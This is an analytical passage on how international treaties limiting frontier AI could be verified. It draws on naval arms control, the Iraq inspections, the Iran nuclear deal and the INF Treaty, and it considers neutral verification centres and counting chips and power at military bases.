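States have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they can count from outside. Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and others agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to agree on aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. Very large data centres are somewhat like warships in this respect, but the models inside them are much harder to judge from outside.

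*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the problems posed by a technology with both civilian and military uses depend on how easily an inspector can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. Frontier AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors need to look closely. It is also deeply embedded, so they could find more secrets.

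AI data centres hold unusually valuable secrets, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas a missile inspector who learned a few design details would not have a missile. Inspection could therefore spread the technology that the treaty was meant to contain. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and secure. A developer would send in encrypted data, and the centre would release only a judgment on compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. Nobody has yet built a centre that the American and Chinese governments would trust with their most sensitive models.

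A trusted outside body could do the same job with human inspectors, but it would need protection against infiltration. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which confirmed Saddam's fears and would give any other government a reason to distrust international inspectors.

Military sites are the hardest case. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases, including some where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice because access to the bases would also have given the United States targets for a future attack. A nuclear breach is easier to detect because a bomb needs material from large facilities that inspectors can watch. A closed military base with its own AI chips would have nearly everything it needed to train a model.

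Following the model of the INF Treaty, inspectors could count the chips that pass through a military base's gate and measure the power that reaches it, without seeing what the armed forces do inside. If the treaty allowed 10,000 H100s on the base and banned runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a forbidden run there would take more than three years at full speed, which would leave time to notice extra chips or a hidden power supply. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same base could break the treaty in little more than a day, and any safe chip allowance would be too small for a major military to accept.
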